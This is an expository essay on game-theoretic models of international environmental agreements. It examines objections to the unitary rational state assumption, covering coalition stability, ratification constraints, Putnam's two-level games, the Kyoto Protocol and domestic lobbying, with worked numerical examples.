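# Objections to the unitary rational state in models of coalition stability

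## The standard model and the treaties it does not predict

An international environmental agreement is a treaty in which states promise to limit something that harms all of them, such as greenhouse gas emissions or the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. No world government can make a state sign such a treaty or stay in it. Since the early 1990s, economists have therefore used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide, to study which agreements the members' self-interest could hold together. Their standard model assumes that each state is a unitary rational state, meaning a single decision-maker that consistently pursues one stable goal, national welfare. The model predicts that only about three states will sign an ambitious agreement, however many would gain from it.

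Real states are not much like the unitary rational actors in the standard model. Legislatures reject treaties that governments have negotiated, industries lobby, elections replace the people who made the promises, and states imitate one another. These facts do not necessarily change the model's prediction or improve it. How the model reaches its result determines what an objection would have to show.

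### The two-stage game

In the first stage, n states simultaneously decide whether to join an agreement. In the second, they choose how much restraint to exercise. Restraint means emission cuts in the original models, and limits on development or deployment in the case of AI. Members set their levels jointly to maximise their combined welfare, while each outsider chooses the level that is best for itself. In the model, members always keep their word, so a state that wants to free ride, benefiting from others' restraint while exercising no more than it would anyway, does so by staying out.

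Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, traces the model to Hoel, to Carraro and Siniscalco, and to Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. They built on earlier studies of collusion between firms, where a similar problem arises because a firm outside a cartel also benefits when the members hold back output to raise the price. The notion of a stable coalition comes from that literature. A coalition is stable if no member would do better by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would do better by joining (external stability).

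The algebra is short. Let q be one state's restraint and Q the total over all n states. Each state's payoff is

bQ − cq²/2

where b is the benefit that every state draws from one more unit of restraint anywhere in the world, and c sets how steeply the cost of a further unit climbs. A state on its own adds restraint until the next unit costs as much as it brings home, which happens at q = b/c. A coalition of k members counts the benefit to all k of them, so each member goes to q = kb/c. Outsiders remain at b/c whatever the coalition does.

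Suppose that one member of this coalition considers leaving. If it goes, the k − 1 states that remain have one state fewer to care about, and each lowers its restraint by b/c. That costs the leaver (k − 1)b²/c. The leaver's own restraint drops from kb/c to b/c, so it gives up a further (k − 1)b²/c in benefits from its own efforts, but it saves (k² − 1)b²/2c in costs. In units of b²/c, the gain from staying rather than leaving is

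2(k − 1) − (k² − 1)/2 = −(k − 1)(k − 3)/2

The gain from staying is one half with two members, zero with three, and minus one and a half with four. With more than three, every member would rather leave. With three, a member is indifferent, and the usual convention that an indifferent state stays gives the familiar answer of three. A leaver's loss grows linearly with the number of members, while its saving grows with the square of that number. Since b and c only set the scale and n does not appear, a more serious problem, lower costs of restraint or more states would not change the answer.

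Ten states with b = c = 1 make the sizes visible.

| Situation | Restraint per member | Total restraint | Payoff of a member | Payoff of an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| Three members | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| All ten | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |
| Nine, after one has left | 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |

Full cooperation would give each state 50, more than five times what it has with no agreement. But a state that leaves full cooperation gets 81.5, and every state has the same incentive to leave. The three-member agreement survives because its members have so little to gain by leaving. It raises each member's payoff by 2 and each outsider's by 6, though the outsiders do nothing new. Across the ten states, it secures 48 of the 405 units that full cooperation would add, or about 12 percent. With a hundred states, the share falls to about a tenth of one percent.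 Barrett likewise concluded in 1994 that self-enforcing agreements do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share a resource.

The standard model is pessimistic because a state that declines to join in the two-stage game faces only a mild response, since the others carry on without it and reduce their efforts slightly. Cheating plays no part in this. Harstad also analyses a repeated version of the game in which everyone abandons the agreement for good once one member breaks it. If the others are certain to notice a breach, members keep their promises as long as each values the next period's payoff at least half as much as the present one, whatever the coalition's size.

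### What the assumption contains

The phrase "unitary rational state" combines several assumptions, and an objection can refute one without refuting the others. In the model, the same actor decides whether to join, bargains over the terms and carries them out. Its b and c add up the gains and losses of everyone in the country, regardless of who gains and who loses, and have the same values before and after signature. The payoff contains no term for other states' welfare, for fairness or for reputation. Every state knows every other state's payoff, and nothing that happens in the game can change those payoffs.

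| Assumption | Objection that attacks it |
|---|---|
| One decision-maker | Ratifiers can block what negotiators have agreed |
| One measure of national welfare | Lobbies pull policy towards their own interests; conflict between winners and losers at home may matter more than free riding abroad |
| Consistency over time | Governments want restraint later but not now, and elections replace them |
| Concern only for one's own material payoff | States respond to norms and reciprocate others' restraint |
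| Fixed and known preferences | States learn from an example or come to want what others want |

The model also makes simplifications unrelated to whether a state is one actor: all states are alike, no state pays another to join, there is a single agreement, and costs follow a particular curve. These matter a good deal. Harstad cites work by Karp and Simon in which other cost and benefit curves yield numbers quite different from three. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) uses a different game, a prisoners' dilemma with many players and linear payoffs, and finds that the number of states able to sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three to more than two hundred.

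States in Barrett's game are as unitary and rational as those in the two-stage game. A treaty with two hundred members therefore does not prove that domestic politics played a role, since a different cost curve might explain its size equally well. Critics need to show that their mechanism explains something about real treaties, beyond large memberships, that a different cost curve would not.

### The paradox and its premise

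The argument usually starts from treaties with large memberships. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, describe the "paradox of international environmental agreements" as the conflict between a theory that predicts very small coalitions and the many large coalitions that exist. They take the name from Kolstad and Toman's survey of climate economics, where it refers to a conclusion of the theory rather than evidence against it. In the survey, the paradox is that states find a self-enforcing agreement easiest to reach when the stakes are small or when the danger is so plain that no other option exists. Climate change lies between these extremes, where the collective gains are large and each state's share depends mostly on what others do.

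*Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues) counts ratifications of global environmental treaties up to 2006. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change had 170, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances had 164, and the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets under the climate convention, had 109. Each count is far above the three members that the standard model predicts.

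But the model's prediction of three signatories applies to an ambitious agreement, one that takes full account of the benefits to every member. The model also allows a large agreement that requires nothing beyond what states would do anyway. In the ten-state example, suppose that a treaty commits each party to one unit of restraint, the amount each would choose without one. All ten can sign, none gains by leaving, and total restraint stays at 10. Real memberships therefore count against the theory only if it can be shown that the treaties require more than their members would have done without them.

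In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that most treaties require little of states. They were responding to scholars who had observed that states generally comply with treaties with hardly any enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement is unnecessary. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to make, so high compliance may only show that they chose easy ones. Comparing treaties therefore requires controlling for what they called depth, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their numerical example, tariffs would be 100 percent without a treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

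The cases that Downs and colleagues describe make it harder to base the paradox on famous treaties. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the levels each side already had or was building. The second round allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Downs and colleagues also cite one analysis that the Montreal Protocol may not have improved much on the outcome without cooperation, and another that it formalized cuts polluters were ready to make voluntarily. They add that most of the reductions came before ratification.

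The weak point in this argument is its comparison with what would have happened without the treaty, which nobody can observe. Downs and colleagues admit that their estimates of depth are crude. Firms may have made reductions before ratification because they expected the treaty, in which case it was deeper than it looks. There are also counterexamples, such as the later strategic arms reduction agreement, which cut warheads by about 40 percent without strong enforcement. Downs and colleagues doubt that this cut was as deep as it seems, because the Soviet state that would have kept those weapons no longer existed, but they do not claim to have settled the matter. They do not claim to have shown that treaties generally gain depth by giving up members, and they write "We do not know" about whether states must sometimes choose between acting aggressively on a problem and building a broad community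 of states.

The Kyoto Protocol adds a complication because its obligations varied between countries. Only the industrialised countries listed in an annex had numerical targets. Developing countries had no cap and could host projects that generated emission credits for countries with targets, so joining could bring them money and technology without requiring any cut. Russia and Ukraine had targets, but these were loose enough to leave a surplus of permits. Kolstad and Toman report that supporters called the surplus "headroom" and critics called it "hot air", and that the United States and others might not have accepted the package without these cheap permits. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. A count of 109 ratifications therefore includes both states that promised costly cuts and states that promised almost nothing. Nordhaus (2015) finds that the theory's prediction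 broadly holds for costly commitments. He writes that it has proved difficult to get countries to join any agreement with significant emission cuts, and he attributes this to free riding.

Uneven duties also weaken the supposed conflict between breadth and depth. Bernauer and colleagues cite Gilligan's formal result that the conflict arises when all members must adopt the same level of policy and disappears when each can have its own. A treaty can therefore have many members and still require deep commitments from some of them. One should then compare the three members the model predicts with the number of members that have real obligations.

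### Do demanding treaties attract fewer states?

The best statistical test of the conflict comes from Bernauer and colleagues. They coded 211 global environmental treaties and protocols for certain features and estimated how each feature affects the number of ratifications, controlling for how long the treaty had been open. Specific quantitative targets are associated with about 30 percent fewer ratifications, while provisions for monitoring and for enforcement show no significant effect. Assistance for developing countries is associated with more than seven times as many ratifications, and dispute settlement procedures with 29 percent more. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that there is very limited evidence of a dilemma and that negotiators need not necessarily weaken a treaty to get more countries to ratify it.

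The results also allow a less optimistic reading. Of the treaty features that Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues coded, a quantitative target is the closest to depth, and the peer-reviewed version of their paper finds that it deters states from joining. An earlier working paper with the same title reported this effect as small and statistically insignificant, so the finding is sensitive to how they specify the analysis. They acknowledge that the null result on enforcement is hard to interpret, since many enforcement provisions may exist only on paper, and a state has no reason to fear a clause that nobody will use.

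The coding is also a problem, because a treaty scores one if it contains any numerical target and zero if it does not. A target that repeats what states were going to do anyway scores the same as one that would transform their economies, even though Downs and colleagues insist on this distinction. Kyoto scores one although many of its ratifiers had no targets, which may partly explain why the statistical model predicts only 64 ratifications when the data show 109. The sample also includes only treaties that negotiators managed to conclude, and the hardest problems may never have produced one. The authors think that, for this kind of reason, they probably underestimate how much specific obligations deter ratification.

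One of their control variables is whether a treaty concerns global or domestic public goods. Those about global goods, whose benefits no state can keep to itself, attract about 45 percent fewer ratifications. A theory of free riding would predict fewer, but it seems to get the number wrong.

A different bargaining rule can also close much of the gap between predicted and actual membership, even if every state remains unitary. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) discusses Finus and Maus's finding that "modesty may pay", since a shallower agreement can attract more participants. In the ten-state example, suppose members give the benefits to each fellow member only two-ninths of their full weight when they set their restraint. If all ten join, each contributes 3 units, the total is 30 and each state gets 25.5. A state that leaves also gets 25.5, because the others cut back a little,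 so it stays by the same convention as before. Every state does better than under the deep agreement among three, where members got 11.5 and outsiders 15.5. Harstad and Kessler report that, in their own model, some shallow but broad agreement always leaves every country better off than a deep but narrow one.

A modest agreement works only if states can bind themselves to it before anyone joins. Once all ten are inside, they would gain by dropping the rule and moving to 10 units each, for a payoff of 50. If states foresee that renegotiation, they are back in the original game, and seven of them will stay out.

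The way treaties grow is harder to reconcile with the standard model. In the model, a state gains from joining because the other members respond by doing more. Harstad and Kessler observe that many conservation treaties work differently. New states keep joining the Ramsar Convention on Wetlands, for example, or agreements on migratory species and sea turtles, while the text stays largely the same. Because the obligation is fixed, the other members do nothing extra for a newcomer. In the ten-state example, a state that accepts a fixed duty of 3 units gains 2 from its additional restraint but loses 4, so it should refuse. Either the fixed obligations are close to what the states would do anyway, or the governments that sign get something that the payoff bQ − cq²/2 leaves out. Harstad and Kessler propose a domestic motive, a government's wish to bind its successors. Whether or not they are right,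 this evidence supports the critics better than the raw count of members does, because a change in the cost curve would not explain it.

### A false picture that may still predict

Economists usually answer the complaint that their actors are unrealistic by saying that a model may predict well even if it describes the actor falsely. No government weighs the whole country's costs and benefits as a single person would, but voters, ministries and treasuries may together lead it to behave as if it did. If so, the fact that states have parliaments and lobbies is not an objection to the unitary model. Critics would have to show that the unitary model predicts behaviour wrongly and that a model with parliaments predicts it correctly.

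Harstad offers a milder defence. His chapter on climate cooperation treats each country as a benevolent decision-maker, on the grounds that voters might succeed in electing a government that acts for them. He grants that simplicity makes a model inaccurate but values it for keeping the reasoning clear. He adds that there have been only two global climate agreements, Kyoto and Paris, so researchers must rely heavily on theory. He considers altruism, reciprocity and irrationality extremely important in daily life but often harder to observe in international policymaking. These arguments support the model as an aid to thought, but they do not establish that it predicts well, and two cases could hardly show that. In his companion chapter on politics, dated the same month, Harstad drops the simplification and writes that "countries are not unitary players", since legislatures bargain, interest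 groups lobby and the government that negotiates a treaty may not be the one that carries it out.

The defence does not work for the predicted coalition size of three, which changes with the shape of the cost curve. It works better for the model's comparative claims that outsiders gain more than members and that the incentive to stay out grows with the size and ambition of the agreement. Shallow treaties and the scarcity of ratifications for global public goods fit these claims reasonably well. Treaties that gain members without changing their terms fit badly, unless they require very little.

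The "as if" defence also fails when a model is used to predict the effects of domestic rules. A negotiator may want to know what happens if a treaty needs two-thirds of a senate instead of half, or if it takes effect only after the next election. A model without a senate or an election can't be used to answer these questions. Even the shallowness of treaties may have domestic causes. Downs and colleagues suggest that political leaders deliberately keep the penalties in trade agreements low so that they can break the rules when an industry will reward them well for protection. In that account, states avoid deep cooperation much as the standard model predicts, but for domestic reasons, so a remedy aimed only at free riding between states would not address the cause.

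### Members, depth and total restraint

Showing that a neglected political factor matters is easier than saying how it affects an agreement. Three questions distinguish the possible effects: whether it brings in more members, whether it moves members further beyond what each would do alone, and whether it raises total restraint, including by states outside the agreement.

The answers can differ even in the ten-state example. If all ten states sign a treaty that commits them only to what they would do anyway, they produce 10 units of restraint. If three states join a deep agreement and seven stay out, the total is 16. A treaty in which all ten promise one and a half units each has more than three times as many members but produces only 15. If all ten promise three units each, they produce 30. An objection that explains why more states sign may therefore explain nothing about the problem the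 treaties are meant to solve.

The simple payoff keeps outsiders at b/c whatever the members do. In practice, outsiders may emit more when members emit less, for instance because industry moves to places without limits. Economists call this leakage. Kolstad and Toman found estimates of leakage from the Kyoto cuts that ranged from a few percent of the reductions to more than a third.

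## Negotiators and ratifiers

In the standard model, a state joins an agreement in one step, but most treaties require two. The government first signs the text, which obliges it only to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The treaty binds the state once it ratifies, usually through a vote in parliament. A state can sign and then fail to ratify, as the United States has with the Convention on Biological Diversity and Russia did with the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court.

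Ratifiers may value restraint more or less than their government does. The state then has two values of b, one for its negotiators and another for the people who must approve the result.

### Two tables at Bonn

Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, developed the best-known account of this problem from the 1978 Bonn summit of seven Western leaders. The United States wanted Germany and Japan to stimulate their economies to pull the West out of the slump that followed the first oil shock. The Germans and Japanese complained about how much oil America imported. At Bonn, Chancellor Schmidt agreed to a stimulus of 1 percent of Germany's national product, Prime Minister Fukuda promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on domestic oil by the end of 1980. The governments carried out almost all of these commitments.

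Each government contained a faction that already wanted the policy foreign governments were demanding but could not get it adopted at home. Schmidt's advisers favoured a stimulus, while the finance ministry, the banks and a coalition partner opposed it. Schmidt publicly resisted to the end, but Putnam writes that he privately "let himself be pushed". American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports.

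Foreign pressure helped these factions partly because it created options that no domestic bargain could offer. Some opponents of higher oil prices might have accepted them in return for more export jobs, but those jobs depended on faster growth abroad, which only foreign governments could promise. In what Putnam calls synergistic linkage, a new option splits the old majority without changing anyone's preferences. Koenig and Hug (2000) find something similar in the Maastricht Treaty, where combining economic with political union widened the range of terms that governments could get through their parliaments.

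A model with one decision-maker per state does not fit the Bonn summit well, because it is hard to say what "the" German position on stimulus was. The evidence is a single case, however. Putnam's central claim is that the governments would very probably not have adopted these policies without the summit, and he concedes that this is hard to establish. If he is right, domestic division deepened the cooperation but did not add members, because the seven participants were fixed in advance.

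### Win-sets and two kinds of defection

Putnam pictures each leader negotiating at two tables, with foreign leaders at the international one and party figures, ministries and interest groups at the domestic one. A leader who satisfies only one side gets no agreement or loses office. The win-set is the set of all international deals that the domestic side would accept in a yes-or-no vote, and an agreement is possible only where the win-sets of all negotiating parties overlap.

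Ratification can take place without a formal vote. If trade unions refuse to cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with the International Monetary Fund, ratification has in effect failed. Dictatorships can also have ratifiers, such as an army that must consent.

Several things determine the size of a win-set:

- The less ratifiers lose if there is no agreement, the fewer deals they accept. Putnam therefore expects large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements.
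- A two-thirds rule shrinks the win-set compared with a simple majority. Strong party discipline enlarges it.
- Favours to wavering legislators enlarge it. Carter's White House offered public works projects to win senators' votes for the Panama Canal treaty.
- Publicity often shrinks it by drawing in people who have little to lose from failure.

Disagreement at home can also enlarge a win-set. Suppose there are two possible treaties, A and B, and 45 percent of ratifiers would accept only A, 45 percent would accept only B, and 10 percent would accept either. Both treaties then pass with 55 percent. If 90 percent would accept only A, then only A can pass, and a foreign government that needs B gets nothing. In Putnam's example, a divided country is the easier partner. Disagreement has this effect when it is about what the treaty should contain. When people at home all want the same thing and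 differ only in how much they would risk to get it, as often happens in arms negotiations, hard-liners make agreement harder.

The need for ratification also makes involuntary defection possible, in which a government wants to keep its word but cannot get the approval it needs. The literature on free riding deals with voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its word but gains by breaking it. A threat of retaliation may deter voluntary defection, but it does not help a president who is short of votes. At Bonn, the negotiators seem to have worried more about involuntary defection. Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the deal more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, with no safeguard against his backing out, yet they had questioned him closely on what he could deliver. Outsiders can find it hard to tell the two kinds of defection apart, and a government that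 has changed its mind has an incentive to blame its parliament.

### Tied hands

A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can improve the terms for the side that has it. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a negotiator who visibly cannot concede more will get the better deal, an idea now called the Schelling conjecture. During the Panama Canal talks, the American Secretary of State repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

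Suppose two states must divide 100 units of restraint between them, and the ratifiers in each will accept a share of up to 60. Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 can pass. If the first state adopts a stricter ratification rule and its ratifiers will then accept no more than 45, any deal must give the second state between 55 and 60. The first state has gained by limiting what its own negotiators can agree to. But if the second state adopts the same rule, the two sets of ratifiers will accept at most 90 of the 100 units, so no deal can pass.

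The conjecture therefore concerns how states divide the burden. It gives no reason to expect a larger total, and as more states negotiate, the chance that one state's win-set fails to overlap with the others' presumably grows. Putnam adds that uncertainty makes things worse, because a government that doubts whether its partner can ratify will ask for more in return, and may exaggerate its doubts for that reason.

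### A treaty that has to survive a vote

Putnam called his two tables a metaphor and left the formal modeling to others. Most of them studied two negotiators and one ratifier, which is too few for a question about coalitions. *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints* (Köke and Lange, 2017) combines ratification with the coalition models. An early draft, *Negotiating Environmental Agreements under Ratification Uncertainty* (Köke and Lange, 2013), sets out the steps for states that are already negotiating.

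The negotiators set the commitment q that each ratifying state must deliver and the minimum number of ratifiers, k, needed for the treaty to take effect. Before ratification, an election or an accident may change what people think. A pivotal voter then decides ratification in each state and values a unit of restraint at v, which may differ from the negotiator's b. The states vote in random order, and by then everyone knows every state's v.

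If k other states will ratify anyway, the pivotal voter refuses, since refusal costs nothing and saves the expense. The voter considers ratifying only when the treaty would otherwise fail. With b = 1 and a cost of q²/2, each state would exercise one unit of restraint without a treaty. Ratification then raises k states from 1 to q, which is worth vk(q − 1) to the voter and costs (q² − 1)/2. The voter accepts if

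v ≥ (q + 1)/2k

With five required ratifiers, the voter must value restraint at (q + 1)/10 or more, where q is the commitment. This minimum is 0.6 for a commitment of 5 and 0.9 for a commitment of 8.

Suppose a shock common to all states will put every voter's value at the same point between 0.5 and 1.5, with each point equally likely. A commitment of 5 then enters into force with probability 0.9 and a commitment of 8 with probability 0.6. If ten states are negotiating, each ratifier's additional effort yields the ten a total net gain of 28 at a commitment of 5 and 38.5 at a commitment of 8. Multiplying by the probabilities gives expected gains of 25.2 and 23.1, so the weaker treaty is the better choice. The negotiators would most like a commitment of 10, but given the risk that it won't enter into force, the best they can do is about 6.

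The same calculation for other degrees of uncertainty, always centred on a value of 1 and with five required ratifiers, gives this pattern:

| Range of voters' possible values | Best commitment | Probability that the treaty takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 1.4 | 5.7 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 6.0 | 0.80 |
| 0 to 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| −4 to 6 | 9.2 | 0.50 |

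Köke and Lange report this fall and rise as one of their main results. When the range is narrow, a small concession makes ratification much more likely. Between 0.9 and 1.1, cutting the commitment by one unit can raise the chance of ratification by 50 percentage points. Between −4 and 6, the same cut raises it by one point. Negotiators facing such unpredictable voters have little reason to weaken the treaty, so they move back towards the text they originally wanted. The last row, which shows the limit, includes voters who would regard other states' restraint as a serious harm.

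The number of states that must ratify the treaty matters as much. If all ten must ratify, each voter knows that a yes brings restraint from ten states instead of five, and the required value falls to (q + 1)/20. With values between 0.5 and 1.5, even the negotiators' ideal commitment of 10 would then pass with probability 0.95. That holds only if one shock moves all voters together. If each state's opinion shifted independently, all ten would have to reach the required value separately, and the probability would drop to about 0.6. Köke and Lange find that a treaty should require every state to ratify when the uncertainty is common to all, but may do better requiring fewer when it is specific to each country. *Reaching for the Threshold*, a 2025 article on minimum participation rules, also treats them as a response to uncertainty, in this case about whether other states will cooperate.

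In this game, no voter ratifies unless the treaty depends on it, so ratifications should stop at the minimum. The Kyoto Protocol seems to contradict this. It needed 55 parties, which also had to account for 55 percent of the industrialised countries' emissions. It had its 55th party by May 2002, and many more states ratified after that. But most of the extra parties had no emission target, so ratification required little of them and the model's logic does not really apply to them.

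### Why reluctant voters can hold a coalition together

Köke and Lange also conclude that ratification constraints can lead more states to join negotiations than most coalition models predict, and can raise the gains from stable agreements. The ten-state example shows one way this can happen, even without uncertainty. In the standard model, an agreement of 3 units from each state collapses because the governments, once they joined, would raise the commitment to 10.

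Now suppose that every government has a pivotal voter who values restraint at only 0.2, while the government itself still values it at 1, and that the treaty requires every member to ratify. With ten members, the governments would like 10 units of restraint each, but the voters accept at most 3. If one state left before the talks, voters in the other nine would accept only 2.6 units each, because their approval would secure restraint from fewer states. The state that left would get a payoff of 23.9, compared with 25.5 if it stayed, so all ten join. Total restraint is 30, against 16 in the three-member agreement.

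The voters stop the members from deepening the treaty later, and they make each member's presence affect what the others will accept. No government can do either for itself. But the voters have to be quite reluctant, since the coalition of ten holds only up to a value of 0.25. At 0.3 they would approve 5 units from ten members, and a state would again do better by leaving, with 40.1 against 37.5.

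This answers the standard model on the number of members, but it is a weaker answer on depth, because each of the ten members does only what each of the three did before.

### A veto and an election

Kroll and Shogren reach a less hopeful result for ratification. In their model, two states bargain over how much each will contribute to a global public good, such as a stable climate, and one government faces a domestic constraint. When that constraint is a ratification vote, as in the American presidential system, contributions never exceed what the governments would have agreed without it. When it is an election, which matters more in most of continental Europe, contributions can exceed that level.

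A ratifier who wants a more ambitious treaty has no good way to get one, because a veto leaves no treaty at all. An election lets the same voter choose another government, so an incumbent may promise more to avoid being replaced. Ornati makes the related argument that a government with little concern for the environment might still sign an agreement because signing can improve its chances at the next election.

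Kroll and Shogren's model has two states that are already negotiating, so it cannot show whether a veto would keep a larger coalition together. The two results are compatible, because a ratification vote can limit what each state does and so make membership tolerable for more states.

### The Senate and Kyoto

The American case shows that ratifiers can remove a member from a coalition. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, which stated that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for industrialised countries without setting limits for developing countries in the same period. McLean and Stone, in *The Kyoto Protocol*, judge that no feasible treaty could have met both conditions. A treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so about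 a third of the Senate can block one.

The resolution showed very clearly that the American negotiators' hands were tied, but it gave them no bargaining advantage. According to McLean and Stone, the European negotiators took it for a bargaining tactic and assumed that President Clinton could find the votes. The United States accepted a target 7 percent below its 1990 emissions, and developing countries accepted no targets. Clinton never submitted the Protocol to the Senate. This defection was involuntary, because his government had agreed to the treaty but lacked the votes to ratify it. The defection became voluntary in March 2001, when the Bush administration rejected the Protocol outright.

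The loss of the United States then weakened the treaty for everyone else. Kyoto could no longer reach its emissions threshold unless Russia ratified, and Russia used this to win concessions. At the Marrakesh conference in 2001 it secured almost twice its previous credit for managing forests, which allowed it to emit 5 percent more than in 1990, although its emissions had fallen by 28 percent during the 1990s. It later obtained the European Union's support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. Russia bargained harder over ratification than any other country, even though its parliament could hardly have constrained its government. President Putin's party controlled the parliament, so ratification was never in doubt once he wanted it.

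None of this rules out the standard model's explanation. A unitary America might also have stayed out, and the Senate's demand about developing countries was in part a complaint about free riding. But domestic politics better explains why the government negotiated and signed a treaty that it never dared to put to a vote.

### How far the American case generalises

McLean and Stone tested whether other countries followed the two-level pattern. If they had, governments that expected trouble at home should have received easier targets, and easier targets should have led to quicker ratification. But a country's predicted difficulty in ratifying had no significant effect on its target, and its target had no significant effect on how soon it ratified.

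Domestic politics affected ratification. Among industrialised countries, parliamentary systems ratified sooner than presidential ones, while right-wing governments and opposition majorities in the lower house delayed ratification. The European Union had a larger effect. Its members ratified together, and candidates had to ratify every environmental treaty to which the Union was a party. Poland's parliament passed the required measures because the country wanted to join.

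This is good evidence against the Schelling conjecture in the Kyoto talks. It is less relevant to Köke and Lange's model, where all states have the same commitment and a concession therefore lowers every state's target at once. McLean and Stone would miss such a concession because they compare countries with one another. Most of the 133 countries in their bargaining test also had no target to bargain over, and 27 of the 36 that did were members of the European Union or candidates for membership, which is a stronger incentive than most other treaties come with.

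In *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, Spilker and Koubi (2016) run a broader test on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. They find that requiring ordinary legislative approval makes no significant difference to whether a country ratifies. But they estimate that a supermajority requirement lowers the odds of ratification in any given year by about a third, compared with countries where the executive can ratify alone, and they report that the United States does not account for the whole effect. They also find that the odds of ratification are almost a quarter lower for "hard" treaties, which have at least two of three features: precise targets, monitoring or enforcement, and procedures for settling disputes.

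Spilker and Koubi take the ratification hurdle from constitutions in force in 2007 and apply it to the whole half-century, assuming that such rules rarely change. A more serious difficulty is that negotiators who expected opposition in a parliament may have softened the treaty text beforehand. The estimates would then understate the hurdle's effect, because they omit its influence on the negotiations.

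Ratification may depend on which parties hold the votes as well as on how many votes a treaty needs. Schulze (2014), in *Do parties matter for international environmental cooperation?*, examined how 21 rich democracies responded to 64 treaties. Parties' commitment to the environment affected ratification, but their left-right position had no significant effect. McLean and Stone had found that right-wing governments were slower to ratify Kyoto. That finding may be specific to Kyoto, because its opponents attacked it mainly for its cost to the economy.

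## Lobbies for and against an agreement

Before legislators vote on a treaty, companies that would bear the cost of restraint and groups that campaign for it have usually lobbied the government while it was still working out its position. This lobbying gives extra weight to the interests of those who have organised, whereas the standard model counts everyone's gains and losses equally.

In some models, business lobbies bring states into agreements and environmental lobbies keep them out, contrary to what one would expect. This is mostly because of when the lobbies act.

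### What a lobby offers

Most of these models borrow from *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman 1992), which sought to explain why governments protect some industries from imports. In that model, politicians care about contributions and the welfare of voters. Each lobby announces in advance how much it will pay for each policy the government might choose. A lobby loses nothing by making a truthful offer, meaning that it offers ten units more for a policy worth ten units more to its members. The government compares the offers, chooses a policy and collects the contributions promised for it.

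*The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements* (Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard 2011) counts media pressure as well as money among a lobby's contributions. It also distinguishes lobbies that back a candidate before an election from lobbies that try to influence a government already in office. These models describe the second kind.

Suppose that a government values a unit of contributions as much as a unit of national welfare. An environmental lobby represents a share y of the country's benefits from restraint, and a business lobby represents a share x of its costs. The government then counts those shares twice, once as part of national welfare and once through the money. A state acting alone chooses

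q = (b/c) × (1 + y)/(1 + x)

If x and y are equal, the lobbies cancel out and policy is the same as with no lobbies. Harstad does not expect them to cancel in climate policy, because everyone benefits a little from restraint while much of the cost falls on a few large energy companies, which find it easier to organise. He cites Meng and Rode's study of the Waxman–Markey climate bill in the United States, which suggests that firms expecting losses lobbied more effectively than those expecting gains. Some critics regard this domestic conflict between winners and losers as a bigger obstacle than free riding.

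So far, lobbying explains low restraint but not membership. A government that used the lobbied values both when deciding whether to join and when setting its restraint would behave like one with a higher c. Since c has no effect on the size of the stable coalition, three states would still join.

### Joining to raise the price

Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni (2017), in *Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, add lobbies to the two-stage game, in this order:

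1. All governments decide simultaneously whether to join.
2. In every country, a business lobby and an environmental lobby make offers that depend on the government's restraint.
3. Members set their restraint jointly, and each outsider sets its own.
4. The lobbies pay.

The governments decide whether to join before the lobbies make their offers, so the lobbies can only try to change how much restraint follows.

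The amount the business lobby will pay depends on the loss it would suffer if it paid nothing. Without a business lobby, a state outside the coalition would exercise b/c of restraint, at little cost to business. A member of a coalition of k states would exercise kb/c, at k² times that cost. Once a government joins, the lobby therefore pays k² times as much to soften its policy, or 25 times as much in a coalition of five.

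Joining has the opposite effect on an environmental lobby, which has less reason to pay because membership already delivers part of what it wants. Marchiori and colleagues find that stronger environmental lobbies tend to shrink the stable coalition, unless governments care a great deal about money. These lobbies may still increase total restraint, because they also push states outside the coalition to do more. A column on VoxEU, an economic policy site, describes a similar result, in which rival lobbying leads states to show more restraint on their own, outside the treaty.

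The effect of the business lobby is easiest to see with no environmental lobby, equal weight on money and welfare, and b = c = 1. Each member then exercises k/(1 + x) units of restraint and each outsider 1/(1 + x). The largest stable coalition is the largest whole number that does not exceed

4/(1 − x − x²) − 1

where x is the business lobby's share of the benefits from emitting. The paper does not work through this case, but its equations give the following results for a hundred states.

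| Business lobby's share x | Stable coalition | Restraint per member | Restraint per outsider | Total restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 106 |
| 0.3 | 5 | 3.8 | 0.77 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | 207 |

From a share of about 0.62, every state joins, however many there are.

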